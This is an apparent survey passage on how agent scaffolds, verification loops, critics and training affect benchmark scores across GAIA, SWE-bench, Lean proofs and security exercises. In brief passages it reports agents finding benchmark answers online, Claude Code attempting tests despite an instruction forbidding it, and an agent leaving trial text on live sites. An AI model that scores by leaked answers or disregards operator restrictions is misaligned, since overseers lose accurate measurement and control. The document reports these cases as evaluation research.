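An agent with web access can also find a benchmark's answers online, which a bare model cannot do. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer in the published dataset or in a paper. Dastidar searched 803 stored Leni runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and found links to known sources of the answers in 25 of them. Most of these links were only entries in lists of search results. Counting every suspect success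 as a failure lowered Leni's score from 75.2% to 70.9%, which removes more than a quarter of its estimated gain on GAIA.

### Points, log-odds and errors removed

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between fields with different baselines, and log-odds are a common alternative. For a success rate p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the gain is the difference between the two log-odds. A third option is the share of errors removed, which is the gain in points divided by the baseline's error rate. This is the same as the share of headroom captured, from the previous section, if the best possible score is 100%.

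Dastidar tested Leni on three benchmarks, and the choice of scale reverses their order:

| Benchmark | Baseline | With Leni | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | about 60% | 75.2% | 15.2 | 0.70 | 38% |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 80.25% | 91.25% | 11.0 | 0.94 | 56% |
| BullshitBench v2 | 87% | 97% | 10.0 | 1.58 | 77% |

GAIA seems to gain most in points and least on the other two scales. BullshitBench, a set of 100 professional-sounding questions built on made-up premises, gains least in points and most on the other two scales. It is also the only one of the three benchmarks where the agent has no outside source to check against. The spreadsheet tasks have the firmest check, a program that recalculates every formula, and they come second on every scale. Whether these numbers support or refute the checkability claim depends on which two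 benchmarks are compared and on which scale.

Log-odds are better than points for comparing fields. A scaffold that adds 1.0 in log-odds everywhere raises a score of 50% to 73%, a score of 90% to 96%, and a score of 5% to about 12%. Measured in points, the field that starts at 50% appears to gain three to four times as much as the others. But log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100% and very sensitive near them. One more right answer out of 100 on BullshitBench would have raised the gain from 1.58 to 1.99. If evaluators publish both raw scores and the number of tasks, readers can calculate any of the three measures.

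### Why published estimates disagree

Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a generalist agent that uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent must reproduce the results of published computational papers, and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of real software issues. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

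Gundlach and colleagues used later data from the same leaderboard, covering 18 models, to ask whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. Most of the scaffolds run on only one benchmark, so in a simple regression a scaffold could look good only because its benchmark was easy. They therefore started with a regression that included only the benchmark and the price of the run, which gave an adjusted R² of 0.519. Adding the scaffolds to this regression improved the fit more than adding the models did. Their data are thin for this kind of analysis, and they had Claude Opus carry it out under their guidance.

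The effects varied greatly between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, where models write programs to analyse and plot scientific data, a scaffold that has the model debug its own program in a loop made the models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to Open Deep Research, a research scaffold, helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative order, compared with 50% by chance.

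This contrast supports the checkability claim less than it seems to. A program that crashes gives the agent an error message, unlike a wrong answer on GAIA, but the generalist agent sees error messages too, because it takes every action by writing and running Python code. The self-debugging scaffold must add something else, perhaps a more disciplined routine for using those messages.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the designs to each benchmark. In their comparison of closed-source models, the choice of model accounted for more of the variation in overall performance than the choice of design, although the design still mattered for any given model.

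Starace's controlled comparison on GAIA produced the largest single gap. He ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a design in which one role plans, another acts and a third rates progress, and a design that writes a full plan and then carries it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the design with a rater, a 28-point gap.

That figure leaves out attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two designs with planning. Counting the crashes as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different web tools and no text editor, which may explain part of the gap under either count. The gap on the same questions was only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

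Vats and Golev found the smallest differences. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Each scaffold had its own typical way of failing, whichever model it ran. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out. All three scaffolds are complete coding agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much any of them adds to a bare model.

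Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, provide a way to reconcile some of these results. They use item response theory, which exam designers developed to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty, and split the agent's ability in two:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

They fitted this to results from four coding benchmarks. The models' abilities run from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a range of 8.7, while the scaffolds' run from −3.0 to 1.5, a range of 4.4. Across the whole set, the choice of model matters about twice as much as the choice of scaffold. But the 15 strongest models lie within 2.0 of one another, less than half the scaffolds' range. A study that mixes old and new models will tend to find that the model matters most, while one that covers only the strongest current models may find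 that the scaffold does.

The scaffold range is probably too wide, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. A scaffold tried once, with a strong model, tends to get a high rating. Even so, the comparison shows that whether scaffolds explain more variance than models depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included.

Including price in the regression may also have favoured scaffolds. Stronger models tend to cost more, so some of a stronger model's contribution is counted as an effect of price.

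Averaging can also hide scaffold effects. In Li and colleagues' comparison of OpenHands with PI, one model gained 27 points and the other lost 11, for an average gain of 8 points. A study of overall variation would therefore show a modest scaffold effect, although the choice of scaffold made a large difference to both models.

None of these results tests the checkability claim directly. In Ge and colleagues' formula, a scaffold adds the same amount of log-odds on every task. Their task features include a rating of how hard a solution is to verify, but the rating only helps to predict the task's difficulty. To test the claim, someone would have to let the scaffold's contribution vary with the task:

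scaffold ability on a task = a + c × checkability of the task

If the claim is right, c is positive even after controlling for difficulty. Estimating c requires tasks that range from easy to hard to check, and four coding benchmarks that are all graded automatically can't provide that range.

### Which part of the scaffold does the work

A scaffold may supply information the model lacks, tools for work it does badly, memory, a way to split up long jobs, extra attempts, and checks. Evaluators often can't remove one of these without removing another. For example, a command line lets a coding agent both run tests and read the files it has to change.

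The evaluator can get round this by leaving the tools in place and withholding only the check's result. The test command still runs, for instance, but returns "finished" whatever happens. Comparing four versions of the agent, with the same token budget for the last three, then separates most of the effects:

| Version | What it adds to the version above | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
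| Tools and information, one attempt, no check results | Starting point | Nothing yet |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | More attempts | Sampling without a check |
| Several attempts, first accepted one submitted | The check's verdict | The check as a way of choosing |
| Failed attempts go back to the model with the check's messages | Details of the error | The check as a guide to repair |

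Majority voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice letters do. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so for code the second version would pick an attempt at random, which does no better on average than a single attempt.

Leni's spreadsheet results show that a check may add little when its effect is measured after the rest of the scaffold is in place. SpreadsheetBench Verified contains 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, and a task counts as solved only if every cell in the answer area is right. Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt scores 80.25% on the public leaderboard. With Leni's prompts and other structure it scored 89.75%, and adding a checking loop raised that to 91.25%, a gain of 1.5 points, or six tasks. In the loop, LibreOffice recalculates every formula, a small model trained for the purpose compares the values with what the task asked for,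 and the large model fixes whatever the small one flags.

The small model flagged 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks it saw, a catch rate of 0.20, and the large model repaired 6 of those 8, a fix rate of 0.75. The small model never flagged a correct workbook, so the repair formula reduces to share wrong × catch rate × fix rate. If the share wrong is the bare model's error rate, 19.75%, the formula gives 3.0 points, twice the measured gain. If it is the 10% of workbooks that were still wrong when the check ran, the formula gives exactly the measured 1.5 points. This match doesn't show that the formula predicts well, because all three rates come from the same counts and their product, 40/400 × 8/40 × 6/8, always equals 6/400.

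The difference between 3.0 and 1.5 shows that a part's contribution depends on the order in which an evaluator adds the parts. If the same loop had worked equally well on the bare model's workbooks, it would have earned twice as many points. A fair report gives both how much the check adds to the baseline alone and how much the full scaffold loses without it.

Checking may also contribute more to Leni's score than the 1.5 points. Dastidar describes the 89.75% version as including "self-validation", and the model could run code in a sandbox while it worked, so some of the 9.5 points he credits to structure may come from the model finding its own errors. The comparison is also limited because the bare model's score comes from the leaderboard rather than a new run under the same conditions, and no baseline had the same token budget. Dastidar is also the chief executive of the company that makes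 Leni, and he lists these limits himself.

A higher catch rate would have helped most. If the small model had flagged all 40 wrong workbooks and the fix rate had stayed at 75%, the loop would have rescued 30 tasks, or 7.5 points. Recalculation checks only a small part of what a task requires, so something else has to compare the result with the request. In Leni, a language model does this.

Which model does the comparing may matter too. When the large model checked its own workbooks, it rescued two tasks, compared with six when the small model checked them. This is a hint at most, because each version was run once and the difference is four tasks in 400.

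Leni's 10-point gain on BullshitBench came from making the agent question the premise before it answered, with no outside check. The agent splits a question into its separate claims, and a small trained model judges whether each claim is real. Dastidar also ran 100 legitimate expert questions through the system, and it refused none, which suggests that it had not simply learned to reject everything. But those questions did not imitate the benchmark's tricks, so they are an easier test than real questions that sound fake.

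Two of Starace's three scaffolds plan first and have identical tools, but only one has a role that rates progress. The design with the rater did no better than the other. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the harder questions, it scored 75.2% and the other scored 86.0%. With Claude Opus 4.7, the two were nearly equal, with a gain over ReAct of 1.20 in log-odds for the design with the rater and 1.29 for the other. The rater is the same model judging its own work, so the comparison is weak evidence about reliable checks, but it suggests that most of what these designs added came from planning or from the change of tools.

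Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to analyse 1,634 records of agents working on three benchmarks. Agents that took explicit steps to verify their results, such as writing unit tests or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This doesn't show that verifying caused the success. An agent that gets stuck early never has a result to verify, and a task that is easy to verify may also be easier to solve. Testing for a causal effect would require running the same tasks with and without verification.

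Managing what the model keeps in its context seems to add much more. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the ARC Prize Foundation's September 2026 tests of the model on a set of interactive games that people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The games respond to the agent's moves in both scaffolds, so the 37-point difference can't come from only one agent receiving feedback. But a model that remembers more of the game's responses can make better use of them, so memory and feedback are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues' measure of effective feedback also counts the two together.

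### Training as a rival explanation

Even a clean measurement does not explain why a scaffold adds more in one field than in another. Wei and Karpathy argue that reinforcement learning works best where software can score the answers, so models have probably been trained most in the fields that are easiest to check. A large gain on coding tasks could therefore come from the tests the agent runs during the task, or from skills the model learned by training on tasks scored by tests.

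Training can raise or lower the gain from a scaffold even when the tests and the scaffold stay the same. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks without the scaffold and 80% with it, a gain of 40 points. If training teaches the model to write correct code at the first attempt, it might solve 75% without the scaffold and 88% with it, and the gain would drop to 13 points. If training mostly teaches it to read test output and fix what failed, the scores might be 45% and 90%, and the gain would rise to 45 points.

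Models may also be adapted to the particular scaffold they trained in. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models scored exceptionally high on CORE-Bench Hard when they ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Models that ranked higher in Claude Code tended to rank lower in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialised scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, so that each improves the other, but they add that their data can't show this.

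Two comparisons count against a general advantage of this kind. In Ge and colleagues' ratings, Claude Code ranks 65th of 72 scaffolds. All of its results there come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in at least four other scaffolds, including Goose and Terminus 2. In METR's comparison, Claude Code barely differed from a plain loop with the same model. Claude Code may simply be well suited, with any model, to the work on CORE-Bench, which involves running other people's research code.

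A model can also fit a scaffold that the model's developer had no part in building. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, both scaffolds built by outside developers. Starace's design with a rater helped the Claude models on the harder questions but made no clear difference for Gemini or GPT-5.5. These patterns could come from differences in general training, such as how a model has learned to call tools.

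Running two models in two scaffolds separates a good scaffold from a good match. Suppose an evaluator runs Claude and GPT in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Then

home advantage = (Claude in Claude Code − Claude in Codex) − (GPT in Claude Code − GPT in Codex)

If Claude Code is just the better scaffold, both brackets are equally positive and the result is zero. A positive result means at least one model does especially well in its own developer's scaffold. The CORE-Bench result provides only the first kind of evidence, since the Claude Code runs used Claude models. Ge and colleagues assume in their formula that the home advantage is zero, but warn that this may stop being true as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

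Practice on the task itself is harder to rule out, because only the developers know what a model trained on. An evaluator can avoid this problem by inventing a task, such as converting 200 documents to a new file format, and providing a validator in half of the runs. The difference between the two halves measures what the validator adds at run time for a model with no training on that task. Using a new file format doesn't remove the model's general skill at acting on error messages, which also comes from training.

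## Software, formal proof and security exercises, where checks are quick and reliable

If ease of checking predicts how much a scaffold adds, the gain should be largest in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test an attempt in seconds and report what went wrong. These fields also suit experiments because researchers can remove the check and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

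### The loop in code and in proof

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make an online shop's price function handle several currencies. The agent adds a currency argument, and the compiler rejects the program, listing three other places that still call the function with only an amount. The agent fixes those calls, recompiles, and runs the shop's existing tests. One fails because the function now rounds yen to two decimal places. The output shows the expected and actual amounts, and after one more edit all the tests pass. But the request also said refunds must use the exchange rate from the day of purchase. No test covers refunds, so the agent gets no feedback on that part unless it writes a test itself.

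The compiler checks little more than the code's form, and the existing tests check what the program already did. The new behaviour that the task is meant to add often has no check until someone writes one.

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean is a popular one among mathematicians and AI researchers. Its check covers the whole of the theorem as written, and a failed attempt tells the agent what remains to be proved. Take the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

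1. The model writes a proof by induction and the scaffold submits it to Lean.
2. Lean accepts the starting case and reports one remaining goal, k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)².
3. The scaffold returns that goal to the model, which adds a step telling Lean to do the algebra.
4. Lean accepts the whole proof and the loop ends.

For a harder theorem, the model can write a sketch that proves the theorem from several smaller ones (lemmas), with a placeholder for each lemma's proof. Lean can confirm that the main theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them, so the agent can work on each lemma separately. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) describes Delta Prover, a system that split one problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad into 83 subproblems. Errors can also guide a search. In one of the paper's examples, the model used a library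 theorem whose name ended in "Icc", which doesn't exist. The scaffold searched the library for similar names, found the real one ending in "Ico", and gave it to the model as a hint.

### Software with code execution switched off

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same 200 SWE-bench issues with and without code execution. In the runs without execution, the agents could search, read and edit the code, but they were told not to run tests and did not have the project's libraries. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 together resolved 69.75% of the issues with unlimited execution and 68.5% without it, and the 1.25-point difference is not statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, so the team repeated its restricted runs on 100 issues with the test commands blocked, and it resolved 63%, compared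 with 67% with execution. With only 100 issues in each comparison, a real gain of a few points would be easy to miss.

Blocking a tool completely is difficult. In the runs that only forbade testing, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and about half of those attempts gave a usable result. With full access, it got about five usable results per issue. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) audited 110 Codex runs after turning off the agent's file-editing tool. Calls to the tool fell from 344 to fewer than ten, but the count can't show whether the model made the same edits through the command line.

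A gain of 1 to 4 points is much smaller than expected in a field with quick, reliable checks. One reason is that the agents often got the fix right without help. The two commercial agents made a single edit in 54% to 66% of their runs, whether or not they could run code.

Another reason is that SWE-bench applies its own tests, not the agent's, to the finished patch in a clean copy of the project. Lin and colleagues found that when an agent failed an issue both with and without execution, its own tests had still passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. Such tests often accept wrong patches, so retrying until they pass soon stops helping.

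Memorised fixes could also explain the small gain, because models may have seen SWE-bench solutions in training. Lin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model trained before SWE-bench Verified existed. It resolved 10% of the issues both with and without execution. This is weak evidence about stronger models, since a model that fails nine issues in ten may be unable to use the feedback. Qwen did best, at 15.5%, when its instructions allowed only one test run. With unlimited runs, test output took up too much of its limited context and it submitted more empty patches.

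*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the tests agents write for themselves are poor checks. The team studied six models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the short scaffold that replaced SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of testing, so the team reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by between 0 and 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test files also contained more lines that print values than lines that assert what a value should be. Many of the files therefore helped the model inspect the program without checking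 whether it was correct.

*REAgent* (2026) counts a generated test as correct if it reproduces the bug in the original code and passes once the official fix is in place. Only 13% of the tests a model wrote when asked directly met that standard. The paper's test-writing method raised the share to between 23% and 46%.

Software is easy to grade, but in SWE-bench the agent has a much weaker check at run time than the grader does. If the claim is about the agent's own check, the small gain from execution fits it, because a weak check should add little. "Software" is then too broad a category to predict from, because an agent that repairs a failing test it can see has a far better check than one that has only a bug report.

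### Elaborate scaffolds against a plain loop

METR's comparison suggests that a more elaborate scaffold adds little once an agent can run its own work. Claude Code did not differ significantly from ReAct, or Codex from Triframe, in time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

This is a demanding test of whether elaborate scaffolds help, because Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned theirs to their own models, while METR had not tuned its scaffolds to any model family. METR gave both scaffolds in each pair the same budget, 8 million tokens for Claude and 16 million for GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The commercial scaffolds may still have been at a disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively. At the end of some runs, for example, GPT-5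 in Codex offered further help although no user was present. METR also says that its versions of the two products were "still rough around the edges".

All four scaffolds let the model execute code, so they may have tied because the gain comes from first access to the check, and planning roles and longer prompts add little after that. METR's experiment provides evidence only on whether those additions matter, because every version of the agent could execute code. Scaffolds that allow execution don't always perform alike. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude's score differed by 27 points between two scaffolds that both gave it a command line.

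In Lin and colleagues' experiment, bug-fixing agents scored nearly as well without executing code as with it, which counts against the idea that scaffolds help with bug fixing mainly by letting the model run code. A bare model also lacks access to the project's code, which may run to thousands of files. On issues that Claude Code or Codex resolved both with and without execution, the agent edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in both settings. Most of what a scaffold adds on SWE-bench probably comes from letting the model search and read the project.

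### Seventeen ways to make an agent check its work

A scaffold can also try to improve the check. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways to do this in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They tested seven coding models from Chinese developers on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per model and task. The baseline agent, which could already run commands and tests, solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

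The 17 designs fall into four layers, based on when the scaffold acts and what does the checking. Each range below gives the gains of the weakest and strongest designs in that layer, averaged across the seven models. The last column compares spending on Terminal-Bench with the baseline's.

| Layer | What the scaffold does | Designs | Terminal-Bench (points) | SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
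| Initial instructions | Tells the agent at the start to run and inspect its work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08× |
| Reminders | Prompts the agent to check its recent edits as it works | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12× |
| Completion gates | Sends the agent back to recheck when it tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76× |
| Independent review | Has a separate model test the work and report faults | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25× |

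Only independent review helped on average in every design and on both benchmarks. The reviewer, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call a critic, is a separate, cheap model (Qwen3.7-Plus). It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs it also receives the record of the agent's run. It examines the result in the same environment and runs its own tests, but can't change anything. The agent receives the reviewer's findings and makes the repairs.

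One task was to write a search pattern that would find dates in log lines containing a network address. MiniMax-M2.5 declared the task finished, but it had tested its pattern only on lines with the address before the date. The critic tried a line with the date first, the pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern and passed. On another task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote an old COBOL program in Python and confirmed that the two versions agreed on ordinary transactions. The critic tried a transaction that made a balance negative. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out, which broke the record format.

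In both cases the agent already had a way to run code, and the critic added a test that the agent hadn't thought of. Checking more often without new tests helped less. On Terminal-Bench, baseline agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their editing steps. Reminders after each edit led to a check 58% to 72% of the time, yet the average gain was between 3.5 and 5.4 points. Some of those checks tested the wrong thing. When asked to make a database query faster, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its new query gave the same output but stopped before the query was fast enough to pass.

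Rechecking can also spoil good work. Kimi-K2.7-Code had set up a server that published two versions of a website. When the scaffold sent it back to test the whole process, it published trial text to both versions, left it there and failed the task. The breakage term in the repair formula covers such cases, which help explain why some completion gates lowered scores.

The completion gates also show that extra work alone doesn't explain the critic's gain. On Terminal-Bench, the three gates that rejected the agent's first submission cost 1.60 to 1.76 times the baseline, more than any of the four review designs. They gained 4.0 points on average, compared with 7.7 for the review designs, although the best gate (+6.0) did about as well as the weakest review design (+5.9). In a separate test on Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 62.7% with one round of review to 65.6% with two, but only to 66.1%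 with four. Four critics working in parallel reached 65.8% and cost less than four rounds in a row, because the agent made its repairs once instead of four times.

The gains varied widely between models. Showing the critic the agent's whole record and its claims added an average of 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, but Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 20.7 points and the other six models averaged 3.6. Each model's score on a benchmark is based on about 90 runs, so a gain of 3 points is only about three more successes. The tasks were chosen partly to leave room for improvement, so the gains are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks. Even the best review designs removed only about a fifth of the baseline's errors.

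### The VisualBench result

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks whose results no automatic test can fully judge, such as a playable brick-breaking game, an animated poster and a 3D lamp that customers can adjust. Raters from an internal company data team tried two results for the same task and model, one from the baseline agent and one from an agent with extra checking, without knowing which was which. They then chose the better one or declared a tie.

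The score is a *net preference*, the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost. Initial instructions and reminders each scored −3.2, a completion gate scored +2.7, and the four designs with independent review scored between +13.2 and +23.8. The lowest-scoring of these four designs gave the critic the agent's full record, while the highest-scoring gave it only the agent's changes and required it to look at the rendered result.

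The net preference of +23.8 counts comparisons in which one result was better, even if the difference was small or neither result was good enough to use. A gain in points counts tasks that moved from fail to pass, so the two measures aren't comparable, and the +23.8 doesn't show that review helped more on visual tasks than on code. If review made every game slightly smoother without making a single broken one playable, the net preference could reach +100 while the pass rate stayed the same. There is also no baseline score from which to calculate the headroom, the log-odds or the share of errors removed.

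One model accounts for much of the result. Across the four review designs, net preferences ranged from +71.1 to +92.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, while the averages for the other six models ranged from +3.6 to +12.7. Raters had to choose the only usable result when the other was broken, so Qwen3.8-Max's high scores may reflect unreviewed work that was often broken.

The ranking of the layers is more informative than the size of the numbers. An agent that rechecked its own visual work did at most slightly better than the baseline, while a separate critic helped on average even without a firm test to run. However, the critic could open the page, click the buttons and see whether the game started, so part of each task could be checked without relying on opinion.

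### Feedback against more attempts in formal proof

In Lean, the agent's check and the grader are usually the same program, so the agent can see at once whether it has succeeded. This makes it possible to separate the benefit of feedback from that of extra attempts, which often occur together, by comparing a scaffold that reads the errors and repairs the proof with one that just submits proofs until one passes.

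In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a Lean scaffold, mostly developed at Google, that uses a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs. They translated 60 olympiad-style problems into Lean, 30 "Basic" and 30 "Advanced". The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the Basic problems.

| Setting | Complete proofs tried per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 1 | 4.6% |
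| Independent attempts, any success counts | 128 | 20.0% |
| One attempt, then repair using Lean's errors | Up to 21 | 36.6% |
| Full LEAP scaffold | No fixed number | 83.3% |

Making 128 independent attempts raised the score from 4.6% to 20.0%. Repair reached 36.6% with about a sixth as many attempts, so its advantage can't come from making more of them. Lean picks out a correct proof whenever there is one, so 20.0% is also the selection-oracle score for the 128 attempts. Repair captured (36.6 − 4.6) / (20.0 − 4.6), or about 208%, of the headroom because feedback led the model to proofs that the independent attempts didn't find.

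As in Iyengar's MATH results, repeated attempts added little because the model kept failing the same problems. It solved six of the 30 problems, with an average success rate of about 23% on those six, and never solved the other 24. The difference between 20.0% and 36.6% is only five problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

Other studies found similar results. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a Lean version of a North American undergraduate mathematics competition. It compared up to 50 independent attempts with a loop that returns Lean's errors to the model, then added memory and search tools one at a time. Returning the errors gave the largest gain. Memory gave the next largest, because a model that sees only its last attempt tends to repeat older mistakes. A model that kept its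 own notes proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower cost, than one shown its last five attempts. Searching Lean's library and the web helped least.

*Prover Agent* (2025) reports that repeated attempts stopped helping at about 80 per problem, while repair after the first 50 or 100 attempts continued to solve new problems. Its scaffold starts repairing from the attempt with the fewest Lean errors. This error count is a graded score, which Wei lists among the properties of a good check, but it is only a rough guide because a proof with one error left may still be missing its hardest part.

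The same check doesn't help every model. Kung and colleagues found that the repair loop added nothing for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a smaller model specialised in Lean proofs, although its developers had already used Lean's feedback to improve the model. Requena and colleagues found that stronger models gained the most from their scaffold. In the repair formula, Lean catches every wrong proof of the stated theorem, so the gain depends almost entirely on the fix rate.

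Published scores for whole systems are harder to interpret. *Hilbert* (2025) reports that its scaffold, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 462 of the 660 PutnamBench problems (70.0%). Requena and colleagues list the same system at about 45.9% with one run per problem and 70% with 1,840 runs. Comparing the 70% with a bare model's single attempt would credit the scaffold with about 24 percentage points that came from repeated runs.

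### Splitting a proof into lemmas

The full LEAP scaffold solved 83.3% of the Basic problems and 56.7% of the Advanced ones, while plain repair solved 36.6% of the Basic problems. LEAP also solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none in 128 independent attempts at each. The more elaborate scaffold helped a great deal here, unlike in METR's comparison. However, LEAP also used more computation than plain repair, so its 47-point lead on the Basic problems combines the effects of its design and its larger budget.

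LEAP first tries to prove the theorem directly and repairs the attempt using Lean's errors. If that fails, it drafts a plan in ordinary mathematical language, turns the plan into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas and has Lean confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem. It then treats each lemma as a new theorem. LEAP stores every proved lemma for use elsewhere in the search and can keep several competing plans for the same theorem.

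Splitting a proof helps because Lean can check each part separately. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas and the model proves each one half the time. A complete attempt succeeds one time in 32, so four complete attempts, or 20 lemma proofs, give a 12% chance of success. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model gets up to four tries at each, the chance rises to 72%, still with at most 20 lemma proofs. The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that somebody has already found five good lemmas.

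Lean can't check whether the lemmas in a proof sketch are good ones. A sketch may be formally valid even though one of its lemmas is false or as hard as the original theorem. LEAP therefore uses a language model to judge whether the proposed lemmas are relevant, easier than the theorem and likely to lead to a proof. Kung and colleagues found that without this review the agent may keep expanding weak plans. Even in formal proof, the field with the best run-time check, the scaffold relies on a fallible judge to choose which plans to pursue.

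Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), shows a similar gain from splitting tasks when the aim is to prove software correct. Tan kept the model fixed and compared two scaffolds that both had Lean's feedback. Direct repair solved 46.2% of a pilot set, and a scaffold that also split tasks and revised proofs solved 69.2%. These percentages are only a rough guide because they fit a set as small as 13 tasks, with six solved by the first scaffold and nine by the second. On a larger benchmark, splitting and revising solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved.

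Tan also tried the approach on a cryptography library used in real products, where each proof depends on much of the surrounding code. The first results were weak, although Lean's check is as quick and reliable there as on the pilot set. If ease of checking alone determined how much a scaffold adds, the gains would have been similar on both sets. Tan suggests that the scaffold needs a better way to tell whether a proof is making progress.

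Separating a model's contribution from that of its tools and surroundings is even harder when an AI system solves an open problem in mathematics. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* examined public reports of such results and found that they omit information needed to tell the two apart. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't show how much of the work the bare model could have done.

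### Security exercises with a flag at the end

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness. Competitors break in, read the flag and submit it. The check is instant and almost never passes a failed attempt, because anyone who hasn't broken in is unlikely to guess a long random string. On the rating sheet, a flag would score about as well as a Lean proof for speed and reliability.

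Lean reports which goal remains, while a missing flag shows only that the agent hasn't finished. Command output can show whether a program has crashed or a file is readable, but it seldom shows whether the current approach can lead to the flag. An agent may spend hours on a part of the system that has no weakness while every command works as intended.

The lemma calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an exercise has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the agent gets a verdict only at the end, as when Lean checks a theorem only as a whole, at least one of four complete attempts succeeds 12% of the time. If the agent could confirm each step before starting the next, the same amount of work, spent as up to four tries at each step, would succeed 72% of the time. Most exercises fall somewhere between those figures, depending on how clearly the command output shows that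 each step has worked.

In security exercises, retrying adds little when a model rarely finds the flag, even though the check is nearly perfect. A scaffold that helps the model track what it has tried, or return to an earlier decision, may therefore add more than one that only allows more attempts.

The SWE-bench results don't settle how much execution adds in this field. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusions to bug fixing and suggest that running code may matter more for security flaws that appear only at runtime. Reading the source is often enough to locate an ordinary bug, but in many security exercises the agent has to interact with a live system to learn anything. An agent without execution would score near zero on those exercises, so comparing it with one that can run code would reveal little about checking.

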